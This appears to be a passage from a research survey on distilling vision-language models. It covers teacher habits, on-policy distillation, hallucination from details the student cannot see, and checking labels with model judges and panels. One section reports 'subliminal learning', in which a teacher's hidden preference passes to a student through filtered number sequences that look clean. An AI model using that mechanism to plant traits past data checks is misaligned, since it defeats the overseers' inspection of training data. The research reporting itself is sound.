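Experiments with planted errors measure the damage that wrong answers can do, but a real teacher also has habits that its student might copy. To test this, *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B with a larger open model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the teacher. The study tracked how often solutions end without an answer, a habit that is easy to count. On ChartQA, which contains questions about charts, the teacher ends 99% of its solutions with an answer. On Geometry3K, which contains geometry problems with figures, it reaches an answer within the 1,536-token limit only 78% of the time.

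### Written answers and token-by-token feedback

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of training the student. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's written solutions. The teacher wrote one solution per question, and the researchers kept only those with a correct final answer, which left 2,402 of 3,000 for charts and 1,163 of 2,101 for geometry.

In the second method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution. At each position in the student's text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss at one position is

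$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the teacher's. It is zero when the two models agree.

This gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, which it never gets from training on good solutions. But nothing filters the teacher's output, so whatever it would write next becomes the target, even if the teacher would do badly from that point. The method also needs the teacher's full set of probabilities, so a team that buys only written answers can't use it.

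One of the possible tokens ends the answer. Suppose that at some point the student would stop with probability 0.3 and the teacher with probability 0.001. If all other tokens count as a single option, the loss at that point is about 1.46, and the student can reduce it by becoming less likely to stop.

The table gives the results as averages over four training runs.

| Training questions | ChartQA correct: written / feedback | Geometry3K correct: written / feedback | Geometry3K finished: written / feedback |
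|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 79.9% / 82.6% | 42.0% / 41.9% | 73% / 62% |
| 900 | 80.8% / 82.3% | 48.1% / 40.2% | 76% / 63% |
| All (3,000 or 2,101) | 84.0% / 82.5% | 47.8% / 41.1% | 76% / 64% |

On the charts, training with feedback on 300 questions came within 1.4 points of training on written solutions for all 3,000. When both methods used 300 questions, feedback led by 2.7 points, but this overstates its benefit because the student trained on written solutions had repeated the same examples about 20 times. With a shorter schedule the lead shrank to 1.1 points, which could be chance, so feedback was competitive on small amounts of data but not clearly better.

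On geometry with 900 problems, the feedback student scored 7.9 points lower than the written-answer student (95% interval 5.3 to 10.5). Problems that only one of the two students finished account for 6.6 of those points. Out of 500 test problems, the written-answer student alone finished 95 on average, and the feedback student alone finished 29. Raising the token limit to 4,096 didn't close the gap. The feedback student's unfinished solutions fell from 186 to 168, while the written-answer student's fell from 120 to 50.

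### Did the teacher cause the unfinished answers?

Yang and colleagues also gave feedback training to students that had already learned from written solutions. These students finished 76% of test problems before the feedback training and 62% after it, slightly below the 65% finished by a student with no extra training. The feedback training therefore removed an ability the students already had, though it is less clear which part of the training did so.

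Some evidence points to the teacher. The next table splits the test problems by whether the teacher finished them.

| Student | Finished, where the teacher did (391 problems) | Finished, where the teacher didn't (109 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 73% | 35% |
| Written solutions | 85% | 45% |
| Feedback | 75% | 20% |

Feedback made the student worse mainly on the problems that the teacher also left unfinished. Yang and colleagues point out that both models could fail on hard problems, but difficulty alone doesn't obviously explain this pattern.

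They then had the teacher take over from the feedback student 256 tokens into a solution and gave it 512 more tokens to finish. It finished only 16% of the solutions that the student had left unfinished, compared with roughly 80% of those that the student had completed. The teacher's probability of stopping never exceeded 0.001 at any point in the unfinished solutions. In a similar test on an untrained student's solutions, giving the teacher the correct answer made it finish less often (7% instead of 18%).

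This shows what the student was being trained towards, but Yang and colleagues didn't record the student's probability of stopping, so they can't tell whether the loss raised or lowered it at each point. Five changes to the feedback method failed to fix the problem. The researchers conclude that properly testing the cause would require a teacher trained to finish from such states. The study covers one model family and two tasks, and neither model is close to the frontier.

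### Finished answers matter more than correct ones

The written-solution method had the advantage of a filter that removed both unfinished and wrong solutions. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues trained more student models on 900 geometry problems with looser filters. Accuracy was 48.1% when they kept only correct solutions, 47.3% when they kept every solution that reached an answer, right or wrong, and about 44.5% with no filter.

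Filtering for correctness as well as completeness added only 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.6 to +3.2. Across the full training set, about 29% of the final answers that passed the completeness-only filter were wrong. That filter also kept more solutions (1,645 instead of 1,163), and the extra examples may have made up for the wrong ones. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that training on maths solutions with wrong answers can work almost as well as training on correct ones.

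A team could apply the looser filter with a short script, because a report that breaks off halfway is easy to detect.

### Feedback that doesn't depend on the picture

A teacher is also biased toward certain phrasings. Suppose the student correctly writes that a leaf has "brown rings", but the teacher gives "rings" a low probability because "brown spots" is the more common phrase. The teacher's feedback would then make the student less likely to use the correct word.

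Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Teachers Mislead*, look for such cases by measuring the disagreement on each token that the student wrote,

$$A = \log p(\text{token}) - \log q(\text{token}),$$

and measuring it again with the image and question removed, so that both models have only the text written so far. If the student gives "rings" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, $A$ is 2.30. If the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.05 without the photograph and question, $A$ is 2.26, so the disagreement has almost nothing to do with this leaf. Their filter drops tokens on which the disagreement is large but barely changes.

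With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the teacher and a 2-billion-parameter student, the filter raised the average score on three visual understanding tests from 50.5 to 54.0, and on three visual reasoning tests from 60.4 to 63.5. The largest gain was in counting objects, from 26.4 to 33.6.

Dropping a similar number of tokens at random raised the Geometry3K score from 67.2 to 67.6, while the filter raised it to 72.2. On MathVista, another visual maths test, random removal lowered the score by 1.2 points, so differences of about a point may be noise.

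The problem seems to be worse with images. In text-only maths training, the filter removed almost nothing after the early steps, but in visual training it kept removing tokens throughout. About 70% of the tokens it removed in visual-understanding tests were ordinary content words, and most of those had appeared earlier in the text.

The student learned more without the discarded feedback, but that feedback wasn't necessarily wrong. A word can be predictable from the preceding text and also be true of the picture. If a team trains on written answers, the same habit would probably appear as stock phrases in its labels, and the team couldn't use this filter to detect them without the teacher's probabilities.

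### Correct details that the student can't see

Correct labels can still train a student to hallucinate. Suppose the teacher receives sharp photographs of spotted leaves and correctly labels whether the spots have rings, as they do on 70% of the leaves. The student receives smaller copies in which the rings have blurred away. Since it can't distinguish the two kinds of leaf, its loss is lowest when it gives "rings" a probability of 0.7 on every leaf. If it then always picks the more probable answer, it will predict rings on every leaf and be wrong on 30% of them.

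More data of the same kind won't help, because the missing information never reaches the language model. The training data also has no examples where the answer is that the photograph isn't clear enough, so the student learns to give a definite answer every time.

Two studies from 2024 tried to reduce this effect, using student models that are now old. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) introduced KnowAda, a method that adapts the training captions to what each student can already see. A language model turned each caption into questions, the student answered each question several times, and a judge compared the answers with the caption. If more than 20% of the answers to a question were wrong, Gemini removed the corresponding detail from the caption. In one caption, "three limousines" became "vehicles".

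They tested the method on DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long human-written captions, and on captions that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote for the same photographs. The table gives the share of the trained student's claims that people judged false and the share of the reference caption's details that the student covered.

| Student | Writer of the captions | False claims: original / adapted | Details covered: original / adapted |
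|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | People | 33.4% / 17.1% | 48.1% / 31.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Gemini | 19.3% / 15.8% | 65.3% / 47.4% |
| TinyLLaVA | Gemini | 52.1% / 34.0% | 40.8% / 40.9% |
| PaliGemma | Gemini | 19.0% / 18.4% | 67.8% / 61.2% |

False claims fell in every row, but by very different amounts. LLaVA lost about a third of its detail when trained on adapted human captions. Each score is based on only 20 images, or about 175 claims, so the smallest differences mean little.

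A control experiment also weakens the explanation. Yanuka and colleagues removed random details from the human captions instead of the ones that LLaVA couldn't see. By their automatic measure, 47.2% of claims were false after training on the original captions, 34.7% after random removal and 33.7% after targeted removal. Random removal produced 12.5 of the 13.5 points of improvement, which suggests that most of the benefit came from having less detail of any kind. Yanuka and colleagues take the remaining one-point difference as evidence that unseen details are harmful.

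### Learning when to stop describing

Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B was more likely to end its description when they covered the image with noise, and less likely when they added a second image beside it. The model seems to compare what it has written with what is visible in the image. Training on long captions weakens this behaviour, because the ordinary loss makes stopping less likely whenever the student is inclined to stop but the caption continues.

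Yue and colleagues therefore left the end token out of the calculation wherever the caption continues. If $z_j$ is the student's score for token $j$ and $y$ is the caption's next token, its probability becomes

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \ne \text{end}} e^{z_j}}.$$

The loss can no longer lower the end token's probability at these positions, but it still raises it where the caption ends. After the 7-billion-parameter model was trained further on LLaVA's instruction data with this change, the share of its descriptions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%. The descriptions were also about a quarter shorter, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 77.1% to 74.3%.

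Yue and colleagues used the same idea to filter training data. They used an existing model to score each example by how strongly it would discourage stopping, compared with how strongly it would encourage stopping. They then took the original LLaVA as it was before instruction tuning and trained it on different selections of the examples.

| Examples removed | Descriptions with a nonexistent object | Real objects mentioned |
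|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 64.8% |
| Worst 10% | 35.4% | 64.5% |
| Worst 20% | 27.0% | 58.9% |
| Worst 30% | 29.4% | 58.0% |
| Random 20% | 35.5% | 61.9% |
| Best 20% | 46.6% | 68.6% |

Here, removing examples at random did not reduce the share of descriptions with hallucinations, so the choice of examples mattered. The length of the training examples can't explain this, because removing the best 20% barely changed their average length but nearly doubled the length of the student's descriptions.

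The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of correct labels, though, because some details in LLaVA's training answers were false. Yue and colleagues also tested only long descriptions, so the result may not carry over to short questions about a leaf.

### Do newer students have the same problem?

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent replication in *ReflectCAP*, fine-tuning two newer models on 9,647 of the human captions from DOCCI. The share of true claims in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions fell from 68.3% to 57.1%, while their coverage of the image hardly changed. For InternVL3.5-4B, the share fell from 64.1% to 58.2%.

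Min and colleagues attribute this to details that the models couldn't see, but they didn't test that cause separately, and human captions also differ from a model's in style. They also trained both models on captions that their own method produced for the same photographs. The method prompts a vision model with notes on its usual mistakes and omissions. Coverage rose by 5.6 points for Qwen and 6.7 for InternVL, and the share of true claims rose slightly too. This fits the idea that the kind of detail matters, since more detail is evidently not harmful in itself.

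In a partial counterexample, *Hide to See* (2026) reports that ordinary distillation from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL-Thinking to the 2-billion-parameter version barely changed accuracy on POPE, which was 88.5% before and 88.7% after. But POPE's questions cover only whole objects, so they would not detect an invented window count in a long description.

The tomato team could shrink its photographs to the student's resolution before sending them to the teacher. The teacher would then be less able to describe details that the student can't see, but it might guess at them, as the models that Vohra and Xu tested often did.

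### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

In all these cases, a person could find the cause by comparing the training text with the image. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an effect that this check would miss. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A script discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining replies sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

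Cloud and colleagues found that this largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Their explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to bring its weights, and therefore its other behaviour, closer.

Later work mostly agrees that the effect is far weaker between different models, though it may not vanish:

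- In tests on models with 160 million parameters, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that 97% of students with the same base model as the teacher showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points.
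- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. A student with the same base model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.
- Skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

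Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is, even with a shared base model. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, and that it usually disappeared when they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions) between training and testing. Tang and colleagues observed it with all weights trained, but in a much smaller model.

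Subliminal learning also occurs in models that take images. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a hidden preference can pass from teacher to student through an unrelated task involving images and numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language students on number sequences, then used them to process the prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the teacher's favourite animal more often.

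This risk is probably small for a team that trains a small open model on answers bought from a closed frontier model, because the two base models almost certainly differ. It would be larger if the team later used its student to label data for a new copy of the student's base model. Checking those labels against the photographs might then not be enough to keep out an unwanted trait.

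## Checking answers with other models

Having people check every label is too expensive for most teams, so a common substitute is a second model that checks the teacher's answers and removes those it rejects. The benefit depends on three numbers: the error rate $e$ before the check, the share $r$ of wrong answers that the checker rejects, and the share $f$ of correct answers that it rejects by mistake. The residual error rate is then

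$$\frac{e(1-r)}{e(1-r)+(1-e)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose the tomato team has 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong. A checker that rejects 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones leaves 300 wrong and 8,100 correct, so 3.6% of the remaining answers are wrong. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the teacher and rejects only 30% of the wrong answers, 700 of them remain and the error rate is 8.0%.

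A team can't tell which kind of checker it has from the number of answers rejected. The better checker rejects 1,600 answers and the worse one rejects 1,200, so the worse checker makes the dataset look cleaner. Stricter checking can also backfire. A checker that catches 70% of the wrong answers but also rejects half of the correct ones discards more than half of the dataset, and 6.3% of the answers it keeps are still wrong.

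These averages can hide frequent errors on one kind of image. On the leaves with ragged holes, the teacher wrongly reports an insect 80% of the time. Even the better checker would leave 57% of those labels wrong, so the student would still learn the wrong answer.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer often mixes true and false statements, so rejecting all of it wastes good text. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, describe a method that removes only the parts that other models don't support. They applied it to LLaVA's instruction data, whose teacher wrote about photographs it couldn't see. The method has four steps:

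1. A parser splits the answer into short claims about objects, their attributes and the relations between them, such as "sky is cloudy".
2. ChatGPT turns each claim into a question, such as "What is the current weather condition?"
3. Three vision-language models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) answer the question from the image.
4. A small language model scores how well each answer matches the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average is below 0.5, ChatGPT deletes the claim and leaves the rest of the text alone.

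In a description of a girl reading on the floor, for example, the method deleted a sentence about a bird perched near the top of the scene.

The three models never see the claim, so they can't approve it because it sounds plausible. But the question can still reveal part of the claim. One of the sample questions is "Where is the man fishing?", and a model that accepts the premise will name a place whether or not anyone in the picture is fishing. The instructions to ChatGPT also rule out questions that ask "How many", so the method probably misses many wrong counts, and counting was GPT-4V's weakest skill in the test on aerial images.

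The next table gives the share of sentences in LLaVA's data that contained each kind of error.

| Kind of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object that isn't in the image | 28.1% | 8.3% |
| Wrong relation between objects | 36.0% | 20.7% |
| Wrong attribute, such as colour or size | 33.7% | 17.1% |

Model-based estimates suggest that the method fixed about 70% of the sentences with object errors but only 43% of those with relation errors. Yu and colleagues used the object detector GroundingDINO to find objects and a similarity score from BLIP to judge relations and attributes. BLIP is the predecessor of two of the three checkers, so some of the improvement may only mean that related models agree. A small human check supports the direction of the change. When Yu and colleagues scored 200 examples from each version, the accuracy total rose from 371 to 451, while the quality total hardly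 changed (412 before, 405 after).

Students trained on the cleaned data also mentioned nonexistent objects less often. In descriptions by a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, the share of sentences with a nonexistent object was 35.0% after training on the original data and 19.6% after training on the cleaned data. For mPLUG-Owl, another student of that size, the shares were 32.6% and 22.2%.

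Some of this improvement could come from training on less text, since the cleaned answers were about 9% shorter. When Yanuka and colleagues removed details from captions at random, their student's false claims fell almost as much as when they chose the details carefully. Yu and colleagues didn't run that control. But MiniGPT-4 also improved on yes/no questions, where the length of a description doesn't matter, and its accuracy on the hardest version of POPE rose from 63.2% to 68.5%.

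They also varied the score a claim needed to stay in the data. The error rate below averages several measures of false objects, relations and attributes in MiniGPT-4's descriptions. MME is a benchmark of yes/no questions.

| Score needed to keep a claim | Student's error rate | MME score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.7% | 1,149 |
| 0.1 | 19.9% | 1,153 |
| 0.3 | 16.1% | 1,179 |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 1,207 |
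| 0.7 | 14.2% | 1,013 |
| 0.9 | 13.6% | 739 |

When the filter is set above 0.5, the student's error rate stops falling and its MME score drops sharply. Yu and colleagues think the filter is then deleting nearly every claim, including true ones. They chose 0.5 using the same benchmarks on which they report their results, so the gains at that setting may be slightly overstated.

Many of the false objects in LLaVA's data were things that often appear in photographs with the real ones, such as a car on a road. These errors are systematic, and deleting them doesn't teach the student model that a road can be empty. Yu and colleagues therefore pasted the commonly invented objects into scenes where they rarely occur and added descriptions that mentioned them. This lowered the share of MiniGPT-4's sentences that mentioned a nonexistent object from 19.6% to 16.6% and raised its accuracy on the hardest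 POPE questions to 71.9%.

### Judges that answer without seeing the label

HalluciDoctor's checkers are now very old. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, tested the same idea with recent commercial models. They wanted to improve Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, by training it on questions it got wrong. They generated yes/no questions from COCO and GQA, two large collections of annotated photographs. The questions came in pairs that differed in one detail and had opposite answers, such as "Is there a white drape in the image?" and the same question about a purple drape. A pair counted as a failure if Qwen's answer to either question differed from the stored label.

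One of the researchers then checked 100 of these failures. The model was wrong in 45, the stored label was wrong in 37, and 18 were ambiguous.

These labels came from human annotations rather than a teacher model, and the 37% error rate does not apply to the whole collection. Selecting a model's failures concentrates label errors, because a correct answer counts as a failure whenever the label is wrong. Suppose 5% of yes/no labels are wrong and a model answers 90% of all questions correctly. It will correctly contradict a wrong label on 4.5% of questions and incorrectly contradict a correct label on 9.5%, so wrong labels will account for 32% of its apparent failures. A team that looks for "hard" examples by selecting those where its student disagrees with the teacher will collect label errors in the same way.

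Qi and Wang used three judges: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro. Each judge saw the image and one question at a time, without the stored label or Qwen's answer, and replied "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The researchers kept a pair only if the majority answer matched the stored label on both questions.

| Researcher's verdict | Pairs | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
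| Label correct, model wrong | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Label wrong | 37 | 1 | 36 |
| Ambiguous | 18 | 4 | 14 |

Without the ambiguous pairs, $r$ is 97%, $f$ is 33%, and filtering cuts the share of wrong labels from 45% to 3%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because Qi and Wang also calibrated the judges on these 100 pairs. A later check of 200 training answers that had passed the filter found that 10 (5%) were wrong. Five of those 10 were among the 40 counting answers.

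The high $f$ means that the judges rejected a third of the examples Qwen could have learned from. Qwen had got these questions wrong, so they were probably harder than average for the judges too. Qwen's own confidence, which is related to the signal that self-validation uses, could not have replaced the judges, because it ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than another failure only 76% of the time, where chance is 50%.

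Qi and Wang then trained one set of models on 12,000 verified failures and another on 12,000 unverified ones. They tested both sets on 747 new pairs, which they chose without regard to whether Qwen got them right. One of the researchers labelled those pairs without seeing the stored labels. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly.

| Question type | Before training | After unverified failures | After verified failures |
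|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 66.7 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Counting | 98.0 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Presence of an object | 95.9 | 90.0 | 96.6 |
| Colour | 88.0 | 81.6 | 90.3 |
| Negation | 88.7 | 37.8 | 79.7 |
| All | 87.4 | 80.8 | 92.4 |

Training on unverified failures made the model worse overall than no training. Most of the drop came from negation questions such as "In the image, is there no toaster to the left of a knife?" Yet the audit found fewer wrong labels among negation failures (5 of 20) than among spatial ones (8 of 20). Spatial accuracy was almost the same with and without verification.

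The harm therefore doesn't depend only on the number of wrong labels. Qi and Wang found that the unverified model had learned to answer negated questions from their wording. On negations about objects that weren't in the image, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 4.0%. Verification reduced this problem but didn't remove it, since the verified model scored 65.9% on the same questions. Qi and Wang attributed this to the small number of such questions in the training data. The problem didn't show up on the benchmarks they used during development, where the two models always scored within 0.7 points of each other.

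In another run, they trained on verified pairs drawn at random instead of from Qwen's failures. That model scored 92.0%, so choosing failures added little. They didn't train on unverified random pairs, so the 11.6-point benefit of verification was measured only on data in which more than a third of the labels may be wrong. At the 5% or 10% error rates that many audits have found, the benefit would probably be much smaller.

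### When the checker makes the same mistake

Qi and Wang's judges did not help create the labels they checked. A frontier teacher's labels are harder for judges to check, because the teacher and the judges are similar kinds of model and may get the same questions wrong.

A checker that answers without seeing the label misses an error only when it gives the same wrong answer as the teacher. Let $c$ be the chance that the checker is also wrong when the teacher is wrong, and $a$ the chance that their answers match when both are wrong. Then

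$$r = 1 - ca.$$

The checker catches 70% of the errors if $c$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.6, but only 30% if $c$ is 0.8 and $a$ is 0.87. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so $a$ is always 1 and the checker catches fewer errors for a given $c$.

The values of $a$ in this example come from studies of text-only multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on the public HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard with 349 open models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

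Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer count as making the same error, just as Qwen's correct answers counted as failures.

Choosing a checker from a different company may not help much. On HELM, a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement. On the leaderboard of open models, a shared developer and a shared base architecture each raised agreement by about 7 points. The HELM pattern is more worrying because HELM includes more of the commercial models that a team might use as a teacher and judge. Kim and colleagues conclude that models which look different may be converging in their outputs.

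The closest visual evidence is the earlier test on animals with an extra leg, in which five models from three companies nearly always miscounted. If one had labelled the pictures and another had checked the labels, the checker would probably have confirmed nearly every wrong answer. Those pictures were designed to mislead, so $c$ should be lower on ordinary photographs, but nobody seems to have measured it for frontier models on the kinds of images specialist teams use.

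Shared errors also distort a judge's estimate of how accurate a dataset is. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A weak judge could therefore underrate a good teacher's labels and then remove correct answers to hard questions.

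### Asking the teacher to check itself

The teacher can also check its own answers, but this is where shared blind spots are most severe. The simplest version scores reliability by how much the teacher's repeated answers vary. Like the consistency checks described earlier, it misses any mistake that the teacher makes every time. In *FaithSCAN*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also object that repeated queries are expensive and that the scores depend on the prompt and sampling settings. They argue that outside checks are expensive too, and that errors by the additional models carry over into the result.

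FaithSCAN replaces the repeated queries with a small detector that uses signals from inside the model as it generates a single answer, including the probabilities of the answer's tokens and the model's internal representation of the image. A team can't apply this method to a closed frontier teacher, because the developer doesn't give customers access to those representations. The team could apply it to an open teacher or to its own student.

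The detector learns from examples of right and wrong answers. Tong and colleagues get these from a judge that receives the image, the question and a reference answer, and decides whether the model's answer is consistent with all three. The reference answer gives the judge information that the model didn't have. A team with an expert's disease label for each leaf could likewise give that label to its judge, which would help it reject a wrong diagnosis but not a false statement about how many spots the leaf has.

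Another option is to show the teacher its finished answer and ask whether it contains a mistake, but a model may be lenient towards its own writing. There is little evidence for this on visual tasks. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected answers from five open vision-language models and had one of them, Gemma 3, check all the answers for hallucinations. Gemma 3 rated its own answers as less likely to contain hallucinations than the other models' answers. But the version they used has 27 billion parameters and the other four models have 8 billion each, so its answers may really have been better.

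The judge in their study was often wrong about every model's answers, which is a more basic problem. It had to choose one of six labels: an invented item, a wrong description, misread text, a wrong count, some other error, or no error. Mickus and colleagues counted its choice as correct if any of three human annotators had chosen the same label. Even so, it was correct on only 54% of Gemma 3's own answers and on 46% to 57% of the other models'. Naming the type of error is harder than spotting one, but the judge also missed many hallucinations that people found and flagged many answers that people accepted. Mickus and colleagues chose questions and images that tend to provoke mistakes, and a frontier judge would probably do better.

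### How much a panel of judges adds

If one judge misses too many errors, a team can add more. With independent judges this would work very well, for the same reason that a majority of many random labels is usually right. In practice their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the overlap with a standard formula from survey statistics. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

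$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine together were worth 2.18 independent votes. The first five provided 1.96 of those votes, and adding more similar models would never raise the total above about 2.6.

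All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, almost none of those answers would have been wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the best of 15 models also beat the majority vote, scoring 90.5% against 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

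These figures may make the judges look worse than they are. In Kohli's test, the correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed a great deal on a third of the pairs, so some of the judges' errors were defensible readings. The formula also describes the average overlap, so a panel could have many independent votes on easy questions and hardly more than one on those the teacher gets wrong.

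### Errors that survive agreement

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had better results with a panel and also measured what the panel missed. Their task was to label a claim about a product, such as "colour: silver", as "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown", using only the product's text description. They generated 12,726 examples and had seven models judge each one with three different prompts, for 21 votes per example. The whole check cost $290.50, or about 2.3 cents per product.

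The majority vote matched the generated label in 88.9% of cases, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted those labels without further review. An expert reviewed the other 1,416 cases and found the generated label wrong in 67% of them.

To find out how many of the accepted labels were wrong, an expert reviewed 400 of them and overturned 12. A second expert, who couldn't see the panel's answer or the first expert's, disagreed with the panel on 5.

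| Panel's vote | Labels reviewed | First expert disagreed | Second expert disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Split | 300 | 12 | 5 |

Split votes are over-represented in this sample. After correcting for that, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the accepted labels are wrong. They estimate that accuracy across the whole dataset rose from 90.5% before the check to 97.9% after the expert settled the disputed cases.

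These results provide the values for the filter formula. The original error rate $e$ was 9.5%, and the panel disputed about 78% of the wrong labels and 4% of the correct ones. If the team had deleted every disputed label instead of paying an expert, the residual error rate would have been the same 2.4%, but the team would also have lost about 470 correct labels, concentrated in the kinds of example that the panel found difficult.

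The 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Using different models improved accuracy more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each were 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Unlike in Kohli's test, no single judge beat the full panel.

The experts found no errors in 100 unanimous labels, whereas 9% of unanimous answers were wrong in Kohli's test. With a sample of 100, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.7%. One likely reason for the difference is that the product task has clearer answers, since the information is either in the text or missing from it. Another is that Scarinci and colleagues altered each product on purpose to make the claim right, wrong or impossible to check, and used the intended result as the label. A wrong label could survive only if the judges agreed with it, even though it didn't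 come from their own reading of the text. When a frontier model writes both the question and the answer from a picture of a leaf, the label is itself a model's reading of the picture, so agreement from other models is weaker evidence that it is correct.

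## Whether discarding low-rated data improves the trained model

A filter can lower the share of wrong labels and still make the student worse, because it also removes correct answers and changes the mix of question types. Researchers have tested the effect directly by training the same student on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering raised the average score by about seven points in one project and lowered it by up to 3.6 points in another.

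### Filters that helped

The seven-point gain comes from *MAmmoTH-VL* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which used open models to rewrite the short answers in 60 public datasets as longer ones with step-by-step reasoning. A text-only model rewrote the captions, and InternVL2-Llama3-76B, a vision-language model, rewrote everything else. The same vision-language model then judged the results, including its own. It was given the image, the question and the answer, and replied "Yes" if it judged the question-answer pair relevant, consistent and accurate. Guo and colleagues assumed that the model would be better at checking answers than at writing them.

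| Kind of data | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 1.10 million | 0.50 million | 55% |
| Charts | 7.33 million | 3.78 million | 48% |
| Captions | 0.24 million | 0.20 million | 18% |
| Maths | 0.59 million | 0.52 million | 12% |
| Other | 1.32 million | 1.18 million | 10% |
| General questions | 1.73 million | 1.58 million | 8% |
| All | 12.31 million | 7.76 million | 37% |

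In one example, rewriting a chart question replaced a correct answer with a faulty one. The original question asked for a single value, and its answer, 64, was right. The rewritten question asked for the average support for NATO in the United States and Germany. The model misread 57 as 54 and 59 as 65, so it put Germany ahead when the United States was slightly ahead.

To check the judge, Guo and colleagues had three people rate 60 items as good or bad. The average kappa between people was 0.55, and it rose to 0.64 when the judge took one person's place. With 60 items, each kappa is uncertain by roughly ±0.2, so the judge may be no more consistent than the people. Kappa also doesn't measure the shares of wrong and correct answers that the judge rejects, which determine the residual error rate.

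They then trained two students, each with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, one on a million samples taken before filtering and the other on a million taken after. The table also includes the scores of a student trained on the original short answers.

| Benchmark | Original answers | Rewritten, unfiltered | Rewritten, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 56.5 | 26.8 | 63.0 |
| MMStar (multiple choice) | 43.3 | 14.0 | 44.6 |
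| InfoVQA (infographics) | 47.3 | 41.5 | 48.0 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 76.6 | 71.7 | 76.5 |
| MMBench (multiple choice) | 67.8 | 58.6 | 65.1 |
| MathVista (visual maths) | 40.4 | 39.5 | 42.0 |
| Average of 15 benchmarks | 48.3 | 42.6 | 49.9 |

Without filtering, the rewritten answers were worse training data than the original short answers. With filtering, they produced a student model that scored 1.6 points higher than one trained on the originals.

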